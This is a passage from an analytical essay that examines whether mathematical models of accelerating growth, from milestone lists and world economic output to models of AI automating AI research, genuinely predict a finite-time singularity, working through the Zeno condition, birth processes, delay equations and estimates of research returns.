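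The two conditions are logically separate, but in many feedback loops the same quantity drives both. Ord discusses a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which faster computers speed up the research that produces the next computers, so the length of a round is inversely proportional to computing speed. If speed rises by the same amount every round, the lengths go 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity. If speed rises as the square of the number of rounds, the lengths go 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, and there is a singularity. The size of the gains does matter in such a loop, but only because larger gains shorten the rounds.

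### Items that arrive at random

In the model by Steel and colleagues, steps have no fixed length. The model is a pure birth process, in which a count rises by one at a time after a random wait. When the count is k, rises occur at a rate F(k), so the average wait is 1/F(k). Individual waits vary around this average and can be arbitrarily short.

Such a process is explosive if the count reaches infinity in a finite time. A classical result, the Feller–Lundberg theorem, gives the criterion. As Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, state it, the process explodes exactly when

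1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite. This is the Zeno condition applied to average waits. One direction is easy to see. If the averages add up to a finite number, the total wait has a finite average, and that would be impossible if the total had any chance of being infinite. The other direction relies on the waits being independent of each other. If the averages add up to infinity, lucky short waits cannot make up for it.

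Rosenthal's *Supplement for the end of Section 4.4*, a note to a textbook on random processes, gives a simple example. A count starts at 1 and moves from i to i + 1 at a rate of 2^i per second. The average waits are half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so the count passes through every whole number in one second on average, even though it only ever rises in steps of one.

A rate proportional to the count is again the borderline. The average waits then shrink like 1/k, so their sum is infinite and the count grows exponentially without exploding. If the rate is the square of the count, the waits add up to 1.64 on average. The smooth equation dA/dt = A², starting from 1, has its singularity at time 1, so counting in whole numbers delays the singularity by about two-thirds on average but does not remove it. The date also becomes uncertain. When Gottfried and Großkinsky simulated 10,000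 runs with a quadratic rate, 3,112 had exploded by time 1 and 9,088 by time 3.

Steel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to combinations. If λ_n is the rate at which n items produce a new one, the average time for the number of items to reach infinity is the sum of 1/λ_n over every n from the starting number up, and the variance of that time is the sum of 1/λ_n². Both sums are finite if groups of two or more items can combine, because the number of pairs alone grows roughly as the square of the number of items.

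They point out that population genetics has a process of this kind, run backwards. Geneticists trace a sample of genes back to a common ancestor by letting pairs of family lines merge at random. With n lines there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so merging is very fast while there are many lines. Even as the sample size goes to infinity, the average time back to the common ancestor is only 2, in units where a single pair takes 1 on average to merge. Run forwards, the process models innovation that starts with two items and combines only pairs. The average wait for the third item is half of the average total time.

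Extinction makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Steel and colleagues proved that a process with extinction either explodes or dies out with probability 1, and that the average time until this happens is finite. In ten simulated runs with a loss rate of 1%, seven exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards, while smaller ones could still explode or die out.

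These simulations moved in equal time steps, so none could reach infinity, and Steel and colleagues treated 5,000 items as infinity instead. Without extinction, their runs reached that number after about 250 time units on average, close to the 242 at which the theory predicts infinity. The versions with and without a singularity are the same model for almost any practical purpose.

Separate time steps prevent the singularity, but separate items do not in this model, because a new item can take part in a combination as soon as it exists. If each item instead needed a fixed time, say a year, before anyone could build on it, only the original items could combine during the first year. They would do so at a fixed rate and produce a finite number of new items. During the second year, the usable stock would be no larger than the total at the end of the first, so the output would again be finite,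 and the same would hold for every later year. The count could become enormous, and the gaps between new items could become as short as you like, but the count would never become infinite in a finite time, because each new item would still have to wait a year before it could contribute.

### Feedback after a fixed delay

The same reasoning applies to growth that has no steps at all. Ord mentions the equation

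dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

in which the speed of growth depends on the value of A a fixed time T earlier. Let T be one year. To work out growth over the coming year, we need only the values of A over the past year, which we already know. They are finite, so the speed of growth is finite throughout the coming year, and so is A at the end of it. The new values then determine growth over the following year. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes this procedure, known as the method of steps, as a way of solving such equations one interval at a time. For this equation it also shows that a singularity is impossible, since every date comes after finitely many intervals.

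A smooth model can grow more slowly than a stepped one. Take f(A) = 0.1·A², with a delay of one year and A = 1 until year 0. The delayed curve reaches 1.100 after one year and 1.210 after two, while the yearly steps in the table above reach 1.221 after two. The delayed curve never overtakes the steps, because in any given year it uses values from the year before, and none of those is higher than the year-end value that the stepped rule uses.

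The delay has to apply to enough of the feedback, however. Busse (2024), in *Stochastic Delay Differential Equations have blow-up solutions…*, summarises a useful test by the mathematicians Ishiwata and Nakata for equations that mix present and past values. Replace the past value with a constant. Under a mild condition, the original equation can have a singularity only if the simplified one can. Two examples show how this works:

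- In dA/dt = 0.1·A(t)·A(t − 1), the simplified equation has growth proportional to A. That is exponential, so there is no singularity, although the same equation without the delay is the r = 2 hyperbola.
- In dA/dt = 0.1·A(t)² + A(t − 1), the squared term acts immediately. The simplified equation keeps its singularity, and so does the original.

Busse extends the result to equations with random noise.

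A delay that varies does not necessarily remove the singularity. Suppose growth depends on an average of all past values, with weights that fade exponentially into the past. Most of the feedback is then late, but a little is nearly immediate. Ichida's earlier paper, *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026), proves that if growth is this average raised to any power above 1, a singularity always occurs, however slowly the weights fade.

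The running example makes the contrast plain. With growth equal to 0.1 times the square of the quantity, and A = 1 until year 0, the timing of the feedback gives three different outcomes:

| Timing of the feedback | Singularity |
|---|---|
| immediate | year 10 |
| spread out, one year late on average | shortly before year 16 |
| exactly one year late | none |

The last two rows have the same average delay, but the shortest delay is zero in the spread-out case and a year in the other. In the spread-out case, A rises even more abruptly at the end than it does without a delay, growing as 1/(t* − t)³ rather than 1/(t* − t) close to t*.

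Adding a fixed delay can sometimes cause a singularity rather than prevent one. Ichida reviews work in which adding a constant delay to a standard model of oscillations caused a singularity that the delay-free model did not have. Such models also contain immediate feedback, so they do not contradict the argument above.

Ord adds that if the delay itself shrinks to zero fast enough, the singularity returns. That is the smooth counterpart of the Zeno condition.

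### Continuing the milestone forecast

We can now check the forecast of two further milestones that Bellina and colleagues offer as an illustration that singularities do not apply to discrete models. They calculate it with the rule

new ρ = ρ + βρ²·Δt

where ρ is the pace of milestones and Δt is the length of a step. The TAP equation has steps of equal length. Here, however, the three authors let each step last until the next milestone, so Δt is 1/ρ, and the rule becomes

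new ρ = (1 + β)·ρ

With their fitted β of 0.513, each gap is the previous one divided by 1.513. The first gap is 45 years, from 1970 to 2015, and the next two extend the forecast to 2065. They end the forecast there and say that it "bypasses the singularity" of 2058.

It bypasses that date, but if we keep applying the rule, we soon run into another. The gap after 2065 is 13 years, then come gaps of 8.6, 5.7 and 3.8. The 30th milestone falls in 2077, the 31st in 2086, the 32nd in 2092 and the 33rd in 2095. All the gaps together add up to

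45/(1 − 1/1.513) ≈ 133 years

so infinitely many milestones occur before about 2103, and the rule gives no value for any later date. Both of Ord's conditions hold. This is also a singularity by the definition that Bellina and colleagues use themselves. Their stepwise forecast postpones the singularity by 45 years.

The date of 2103 is partly a product of the approximation. In the equation behind their model, each milestone multiplies the pace by 1 + α, or 1.67. The rule uses 1.513 because it calculates the increase from the pace at the start of each gap and leaves out acceleration within the gap. If we instead treat milestones as a birth process, with the pace jumping by 67% at each one, the average gaps add up to 112 years and the expected date of the singularity is about 2082. Counting from the last milestone in 2015, the standard deviation is 34 years, mostly because the wait for the next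 milestone is uncertain.

If we apply the same rule in fixed steps of ten years, starting from 1970, the pace is finite on every date, though it reaches 31 million milestones a year by 2120.

| How the model moves forward | Singularity |
|---|---|
| smoothly | 2058 |
| one random milestone at a time, pace × 1.67 | about 2082, on average |
| one milestone at a time, pace × 1.513 | about 2103 |
| in steps of ten years | none |

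All four rows start from the same fitted pace, which depends on doubtful dates for the recent events, so none is worth much as a forecast. But they show that counting milestones one by one does not remove the singularity. Only the last row has no singularity, and it is also the only one with a minimum step.

The effect of a minimum depends on the form it takes. Suppose no two milestones can be less than a year apart. Under the rule of Bellina and colleagues, progress then levels off at one milestone a year around 2101, with neither a singularity nor an explosion. Such a limit would be hard to defend, because separate groups can make separate discoveries in the same week. A more plausible limit is that people need some time to absorb a milestone before it can speed up the next ones. That would also rule out a singularity, but milestones could still accumulate extremely fast, as they do with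 ten-year steps.

Bellina and colleagues give no minimum of either kind. Even without one, a singularity is not certain, because gaps that shrink as slowly as 1/n add up to an infinite time. But the gaps in their model shrink by a constant factor, which is easily fast enough to produce a singularity. To show that the singularity is an artefact, they would need evidence about how quickly one development in the history of life or technology can begin to affect the next. The fact that the developments are separate events is not evidence of this.

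## Can separate events be mistaken for a smooth hyperbola?

All the milestone forecasts above start from a hyperbolic rise in the pace of events over billions of years, and they differ only in how they continue it. But the rise may come from the way people compile lists of events, in which case there is no acceleration to continue, whether smoothly or in steps.

It is easy to get a hyperbola out of a list. Take four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. As Bellina and colleagues do for their milestones, we can divide one by the gap to the next event to get a pace:

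| Years before the present | Gap to the next event | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 250 | 125 | 0.008 |

In every row, the pace is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points form a straight line with a slope of −1, as for any hyperbola of this kind, and the singularity falls today. Ratios other than one half also produce a hyperbola. If each event were a third as far back as the one before, the pace would be 1.5 divided by the number of years before the present, and the singularity would still fall today.

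A chronicler can produce such a list from a history with no acceleration. Suppose one notable event happens every year, and the chronicler records one in 500 of the events from around 1,000 years ago, one in 50 from a century ago and one in five from ten years ago. The recorded number of events per year is then 2 divided by the number of years before the present, exactly as in the table, although the true rate is constant. Historians have good reasons to work roughly like this, because more records survive from recent times and recent events matter more to readers.

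### The two milestone lists

The 27 events that Kurzweil took from Modis are spaced this way. Three happened between 10 million and 100 million years ago, and three between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. Most other tenfold ranges also contain two to four events.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted hyperbolas to this list and to Panov's, and found constants of 2.054 and 1.886. A list in which each event is half as far from the singularity as the one before gives exactly 2. The events on both lists are therefore roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which could reflect history itself or how the compilers chose events.

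The closeness of the fit, 99.9% for the longer list, does not help us decide. If we placed each of 27 events at a random point between the previous event and the present, a straight line on logarithmic scales would still typically account for about 98% of the variation. The dates span so many powers of ten that even large irregularities hardly show. The real list fits better because its events are more evenly spaced, as we would expect from a compiler dividing the past into chapters.

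The fitted singularities fall in the late 2020s, about a quarter of a century after Modis and Panov made their lists. One possible reason for the delay is that people hesitate to call something a milestone until some time has passed, and each list has only one entry after 1950. If a chronicler's attention to events x years before the present fades as 1/(x + 30), the singularity falls 30 years after the date of the list. The last gap between milestones then largely determines the date. On Panov's list that gap is 41 years, starting in 1950, and 1950 plus 1.886 times 41 is 2027, the date that Korotayev fitted to the whole four billion years.

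Modis himself did not expect a singularity. In 2002 he fitted an S-shaped curve to his milestones and concluded that the pace of change had already reached its maximum.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled his own list of events covering 40,000 years, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, with each event about half as far from 2040 as the one before. He then warned readers not to take it too seriously, because he was born in 1963, hoped to see the convergence, and might have picked events that suited him. He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern in the printing press (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber wondered whether such patterns simply reflect people and societies giving equal amounts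 of memory to ever-longer stretches of the past.

We can test this idea by comparing lists from different periods. If memory produces the hyperbola, later lists should give later singularity dates, but if history produces it, the date should stay the same. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes what may be the earliest such list, which François Meyer published in 1947. Meyer dated four upswings in human development to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps shrink by about 60% each time, and continuing them gives a singularity around 2200. That is about 250 years after Meyer wrote and nearly two centuries later than the dates from the newer lists, so it supports neither explanation. Four dates are too few to settle the question, but lists compiled around 1700 or 1850, for example, would be worth collecting.

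Korotayev's main reply to such doubts is that the two lists are independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's list. Modis used 11 sources, all Western, and Panov used 30, mostly Russian, and they had no sources in common. Korotayev expected similar curves but was surprised that they were nearly identical.

Korotayev also compared the events on the two lists, and they hardly match. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both. He finds the correspondence very weak for most of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. This undermines his argument, because if history contained a definite series of major turning points, two careful compilers should have picked many of the same ones. They probably got the same curve from different events because they spread their choices over time in the same way.

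Lists with no sources in common can still reflect the same habits of classification. Five of Panov's entries mark the start of a geological era or period, such as the Mesozoic or the Neogene. Geologists drew those boundaries, and they divide recent rocks more finely partly because more of those rocks survive.

World population grew much faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, so history has not moved at a constant pace. But because a steady history and an accelerating one can both produce the same list of milestones, a hyperbola fitted to that list adds little to the evidence for acceleration, and the date at which it becomes infinite is little help in predicting the future.

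### Dividing by time

Biologists have a similar problem. For decades they have found that evolution seems faster when measured over shorter periods. Some concluded that different processes must drive evolution over thousands of years than over millions. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that the pattern comes from measurement error.

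Suppose a tooth lengthens by 1 mm every million years, and comparing two fossils adds an error of 1 mm. Over a million years, the measured change is 2 mm, twice the true change. Over 1,000 years, the tooth barely changes, but the measured change is still about 1 mm, a rate of 1,000 mm per million years. The error is the same size however far apart the fossils are, so dividing it by the time between them gives a hyperbola.

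O'Meara and Beaulieu looked for this effect in five datasets, covering changes in DNA, body size (two sets), the formation of new species and recent extinctions. They fitted the equation

rate = h/t + mt + b

where t is the length of the interval, h/t is the part that time-independent error would produce, and mt + b is a true rate that is either constant or changes steadily with t. The best fit had a positive h in all five cases, and over short intervals the h/t term made up most of the rate.

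They then tried to destroy any real pattern by shuffling the amounts of change at random among the measurements and dividing them by the original times. A change in water fleas over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 measurements of body size, the equation fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the rates. Equations fitted to shuffled data still explained an average of 85.6% of the variation in the real rates. As a control, they simulated 25,000 family trees with a constant rate of branching and no measurement error. The rates were flat, as expected, and formed a hyperbola only after shuffling.

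The test shows that the apparent speed-up contains almost no information beyond the lengths of the intervals. It does not show that measurement error is the cause. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, explain why with one line of algebra. If d is the amount of change, then

log(d/t) = log d − log t

so whenever d is unrelated to t, for any reason, the slope is −1. In six datasets, they found that the lengths of the intervals alone explained more than 99% of the relationship between rate and time. Natural selection can produce this result even with perfect measurements. If it holds body size near an optimum, size fluctuates a little over any period but hardly accumulates any change. O'Meara and Beaulieu did find that repeated measurements for the same interval varied widely, typically by 59% of their average, but they note that some of this variation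 may be natural.

Milestone rates have the same form, a quantity divided by a length of time, but the argument about noise does not apply to them directly. The numerator is always exactly one event, so it contains no measurement error. The graph also plots the rate against the date, whereas the biologists plotted it against the length of the interval. And if we put the 26 gaps in random order, the hyperbola would disappear, because a gap of several billion years could fall between the steam engine and the internet. The gaps on the lists do get steadily shorter towards the present, and the remaining question is how the compilers came to choose events with such gaps.

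The biologists' remedies are therefore only partly useful here. O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend measuring over windows of equal length. They cite a study of bird extinctions that did this and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the accumulated change instead of the rate. Either method would prevent false patterns that come from dividing by time, but would not correct a biased list of events. Modis's list, counted in windows of a million years, has 15 events in the latest window and 12 in all the thousands before it.

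Fossil research offers a closer parallel to the chronicler. Short-lived groups of marine animals seem to have gained and lost genera faster than long-lived ones. In *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* (2025), Reijenga and Close tested whether gaps in the fossil record could explain this. A group's duration explained 27% of the variation in both rates when they used a standard method based only on each genus's first and last appearance, but 2% for new genera and 1% for extinctions when they used a method that corrects for missing fossils. They also simulated species with constant turnover. The false trend appeared when each species had a 50% chance of turning up in a given period, but not when every species left a fossil.

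Palaeontologists can make this correction because the same genus turns up in many places and layers, which lets them estimate how much they have missed. Nobody can do the same for milestones, because we have no independent count of equally important events in, say, the Jurassic.

### Economic growth: one curve or several?

Population and economic output are better evidence than milestones because they are quantities, so nobody has to decide which people or goods are important enough to include. There is also a reason to expect them to grow hyperbolically, which Kremer gave in 1993 by combining two ideas. The first is that an invention can benefit everyone once one person has made it, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that before modern times better technology led to more people rather than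 richer people, because population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Population therefore grew in step with technology, which makes its growth rate proportional to its size and gives the r = 2 hyperbola.

Roodman fitted a more flexible version to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In his model, the growth rate is

s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is output, s sets the pace, and δ is usually negative and stands for the wearing out of capital and knowledge. B equals r − 1. The shocks arrive at every instant and affect all later growth, so an early plague might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

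Roodman estimated B at 0.55, or r at 1.55, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In half of the model's possible futures, output becomes infinite by 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. He accepts that real economies invest and invent in steps, so output would become "stupendously big", not infinite. He also shows that an accelerating economy can collapse instead if its growth uses up a natural resource it needs.

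The model's results depend on the data used. When the data start a million years ago rather than 12,000 years ago, the model gives early humans a 97.8% chance of never taking off. When the data measure output per person instead of total output, the typical path becomes infinite before 6600 BCE.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had instead described economic history as a few phases of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each much faster than the one before. He modelled this by adding several exponentials together. The fastest starts too small to notice but eventually outgrows the rest, so the total seems to jump to a new growth rate.

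With poor data, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart. The table compares two invented histories, a hyperbola and a sequence of three exponential phases. Growth in the second history is 0.026% a year at first, 0.26% from 1,000 years before the singularity, and 2.6% from 100 years before it.

| Years before the singularity | Hyperbola | Three exponential phases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
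| 4,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 25 | 46 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 250 | 464 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | infinite | 1,292 |

Over 9,990 years, the two columns never differ by more than a factor of 1.9. In the last ten years, one becomes infinite while the other grows by 29%. Roodman uses a published uncertainty scale for ancient population that reaches ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE, so errors in the early figures could easily hide the earlier difference.

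A series of exponential phases can still lead to a singularity. Hanson compared the growth rates of successive phases and suggested that the next one could double the economy in days. Roodman points out that if such revolutions kept happening, they would also lead to a singularity. For example, if each phase has the same number of doublings but the economy doubles 100 times as fast as in the previous phase, each phase lasts a hundredth as long, which satisfies Ord's Zeno condition.

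In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that economists had not used, and found that the best of them fit a hyperbola slightly poorly. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola spanning ten thousand years.

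Garfinkel tests the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means r = 2. A singularity needs only r above 1, so Roodman's estimate of 1.55 would imply one but still fail Garfinkel's test. Garfinkel's results therefore count more strongly against Kremer's curve than against accelerating growth in general.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. He agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 could change the picture, and that the real error might be larger. But he thought this mostly left the question open. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so it should fit better by chance. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth sped up over several centuries rather than in one jump. Christiano added that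 Garfinkel's datasets each needed a different date for the break between slow and fast growth, as you would expect if people fitted two exponentials to a single noisy, accelerating process. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the same debate, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

Many researchers have estimated ancient population, and their figures rarely differ by more than 30%. Defenders of the long-run curve can also cite this agreement, but it is weaker support than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Roodman, who uses these figures himself, explains that the researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement reflects a consensus rather than separate measurements. The compilers of the milestone lists did work independently, but they chose different events.

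Roodman checked whether errors in the old figures could change his results. He raised or lowered them all, adjusting older figures by larger factors, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This check covers only errors that all go in one direction. Garfinkel worried about errors where one century's figure is too high and the next too low. Those are the errors that could make a series of phases look like a smooth curve, or a smooth curve look like a series of phases.

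### Predicting what comes next

The best test is to fit each model to the data up to some date and see how well it predicts what follows. A curve fitted to the whole record will look good whether or not growth is hyperbolic. A true hyperbola should also predict later data, with errors scattered randomly above and below the curve. If growth comes in phases, a hyperbola's predictions should be too low for a while after each jump in growth, then too high as growth stays constant.

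Roodman ran a test of this kind, predicting each observation from his model fitted only to earlier data. Output was well above the middle of the predicted range during the first century of the Industrial Revolution, and has been well below it since 1960. Phases would produce this pattern. He concludes that his model's random shocks do not fully capture how growth speeds up and slows down.

A model with separate growth phases has not been shown to be better than the hyperbola, though, because nobody has tested it the same way. An exponential fitted to growth before 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution by far more than the hyperbola did. Adding a new phase afterwards improves the fit, but it is not a prediction. For a fair comparison, a model with phases needs a rule for when the next jump comes and how large it is. Hanson tried to supply one, but he had very few past jumps to base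 it on.

We can also check whether the predicted date moves as new data arrive. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047. Adding 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later, so the singularity was still about three decades away. A chronicler's singularity would recede in the same way, but the likely reason here is that growth stopped accelerating. On a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had actually doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year.

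Regions that developed separately would allow another test, since a general law of growth should hold in each of them. Roodman considered this but found the records for the Americas before 1500 too short and uncertain, and a separate series for Eurasia would add little because Eurasia dominates the world total. Kremer had made a simpler comparison that needs no long series. He found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change. This is evidence for the feedback itself and doesn't depend on the shape of any fitted curve.

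That feedback is the best reason to take the hyperbola of the past seriously, but it also explains why growth stopped following the curve. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, describes models in which new ideas get harder to find. Growth can still accelerate in these models as long as more output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. The fall in births breaks this loop, and growth is steady when the population grows at a constant rate. The models are therefore consistent with both the long acceleration and the roughly constant growth of recent times. Davidson (2021) makes the same case at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and asks whether growth could take off again if AI systems did the work that once required more people.

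## How do models of AI improving AI come to contain a singularity?

Economic growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restore this feedback, because a company can copy a capable AI system onto as many computers as it can pay for. If the copies do research that makes computers faster or AI software more efficient, the company can run more copies on the same budget, and those copies can do more research.

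Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machine learning theory, put a loop of this kind into equations in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simplified version, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time that AI researchers need for the next. The doublings take 2 years, then 1, then 0.5 and so on, which adds up to four years.

This version has a singularity even though progress comes in steps, because the rounds shrink fast enough to meet the Zeno condition. If progress were continuous, with every small gain in speed reaching the researchers immediately, the singularity would come about a year sooner, after 2.9 years. In both cases, it results from the assumption that research time shrinks in exact proportion to computer speed, without limit.

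### From Solomonoff to Kurzweil

In the original model, people can also buy more machines. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. The first equation turns money into researchers, and the second makes computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff chose 0.173 so that the human community alone would double x every four years, as it was doing at the time. Together the equations give

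dc/dt = R + 0.087·(c² − 1)

Once c is large, this is the r = 2 hyperbola. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. If R is 0.1, it takes 11.1 years. If the budget is a hundred times smaller, so that R is 0.01, it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as when R is 1.

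Solomonoff expected computing to become cheap enough by 2025 for this process to start, which puts the infinity in about 2036. He made this conditional on someone finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and he did not expect anything to become infinite. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough for a century's worth of inventions to arrive in a year.

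*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) examines how much the result depends on how knowledge affects computer speed. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, then V = e^W. When people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, V follows the r = 2 hyperbola.

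Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If speed is only proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But if the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is W², and the singularity returns. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then looked for the boundary between the two cases. Raising x to any power above 1 produces a singularity, however distant. Yet the equation

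dx/dt = x·(1 + ln x)

does not, although its solution, e^(e^t − 1), is an exponential of an exponential. Squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back.

Although Kurzweil is associated with the technological singularity, he preferred an equation with no finite-time singularity, dA/dt = kA·log A. Ord recounts that Kurzweil could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and that he thought the long-run data on computing already showed the doubly exponential growth this equation produces.

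The first of these reasons is weak, because a finite world also rules out endless doubly exponential growth and so gives no grounds for preferring either equation. Ord gives a better reason, which Kurzweil also used. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, because researchers learn from each other's work. If productivity per researcher is proportional to log A, total output is proportional to A·log A.

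A smooth equation produces a singularity if the integral of 1/f(A) is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. A·log A only just fails this condition, because the time needed to reach a level A grows without limit, though extremely slowly, as log(log A). A·log A·log(log A) also fails, as do versions with more such factors, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 is enough to pass. The gap between exponential and singular growth in smooth equations is therefore narrow, and almost any tendency for research to get harder would push a model out of that gap.

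Missing the singularity does not make growth mild. Compare Moravec's equation with dx/dt = x^1.1, starting both from x = 1:

| Time | x·(1 + ln x), no singularity | x^1.1, singularity at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | about 10^64 | 1,024 |
| 9 | a number with over 3,500 digits | 10 billion |

The equation with the singularity overtakes the other only in the last instant before time 10.

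### Counting AI as labour

Hal Finney, in a message quoted by Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns, and also losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. An equation that the economist Charles Jones had published in 1995 has a term for each of these problems:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

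A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies progress by only 2^0.6, or about 1.52. The exponent β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the research needed for the next 1% improvement by about 1.41.

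With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to a growing research workforce.

To apply the equation to AI, recent modellers take A to be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. If C is the computing capacity available for research, AI labour is capacity times efficiency:

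L = C·A

Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers speed up progress more than harder problems slow it down.

Two examples show how small the difference can be. Let λ be 0.6 in both, with A = 1 and k = 1 per year at the start:

| Year | β = 0.7, r = 0.9 | β = 0.5, r = 1.1 |
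|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 357 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite |

With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency gives 1.52 times as much effective research on problems that are 1.41 times as hard, so the next doubling takes 7% less time. The first doubling takes eight months, so infinitely many doublings occur within ten years. With β = 0.7, problems get 1.62 times as hard with each doubling, so each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

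Substituting CA for L assumes that AI does all the research. The feedback is weaker while people still do much of it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one part of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden model a mixture of human and AI researchers in which the AI share rises over time.

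The substitution also changes what the infinity means. If A becomes infinite, a fixed stock of chips can run infinitely many researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also make themselves more intelligent.

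Duplicated effort may matter less for machines than for people. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought to the 1985 paper that a machine n times as large could be much more than n times as productive scientifically, because its parts communicate far better than human colleagues can. In Jones's terms, λ would then be above 1.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers in this field usually report the ratio λ/β, which some write as r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. The ratio is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is, but the two values differ. The two examples in the table have ratios of 0.86 and 1.2.

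Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) collects several estimates of this ratio. The research institute Epoch AI found ratios from 0.8 to 3.5 in different areas of AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency and estimated a ratio of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that a software loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

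Davidson and Houlden's range is so wide that it is compatible with almost any forecast. If λ is 0.6, it corresponds to values of r from 0.1 to 1.43. With the starting pace used above, the low end gives a 13-fold improvement in ten years, the central estimate gives the ten-year example, and the high end gives a singularity after 2.3 years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, read the evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more cautious. Its estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie on both sides of 1, and it warns that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Measurement error is a serious problem when a small change in the estimate decides whether there is a singularity.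 In the two examples, efficiency after a year differs by only about 10%.

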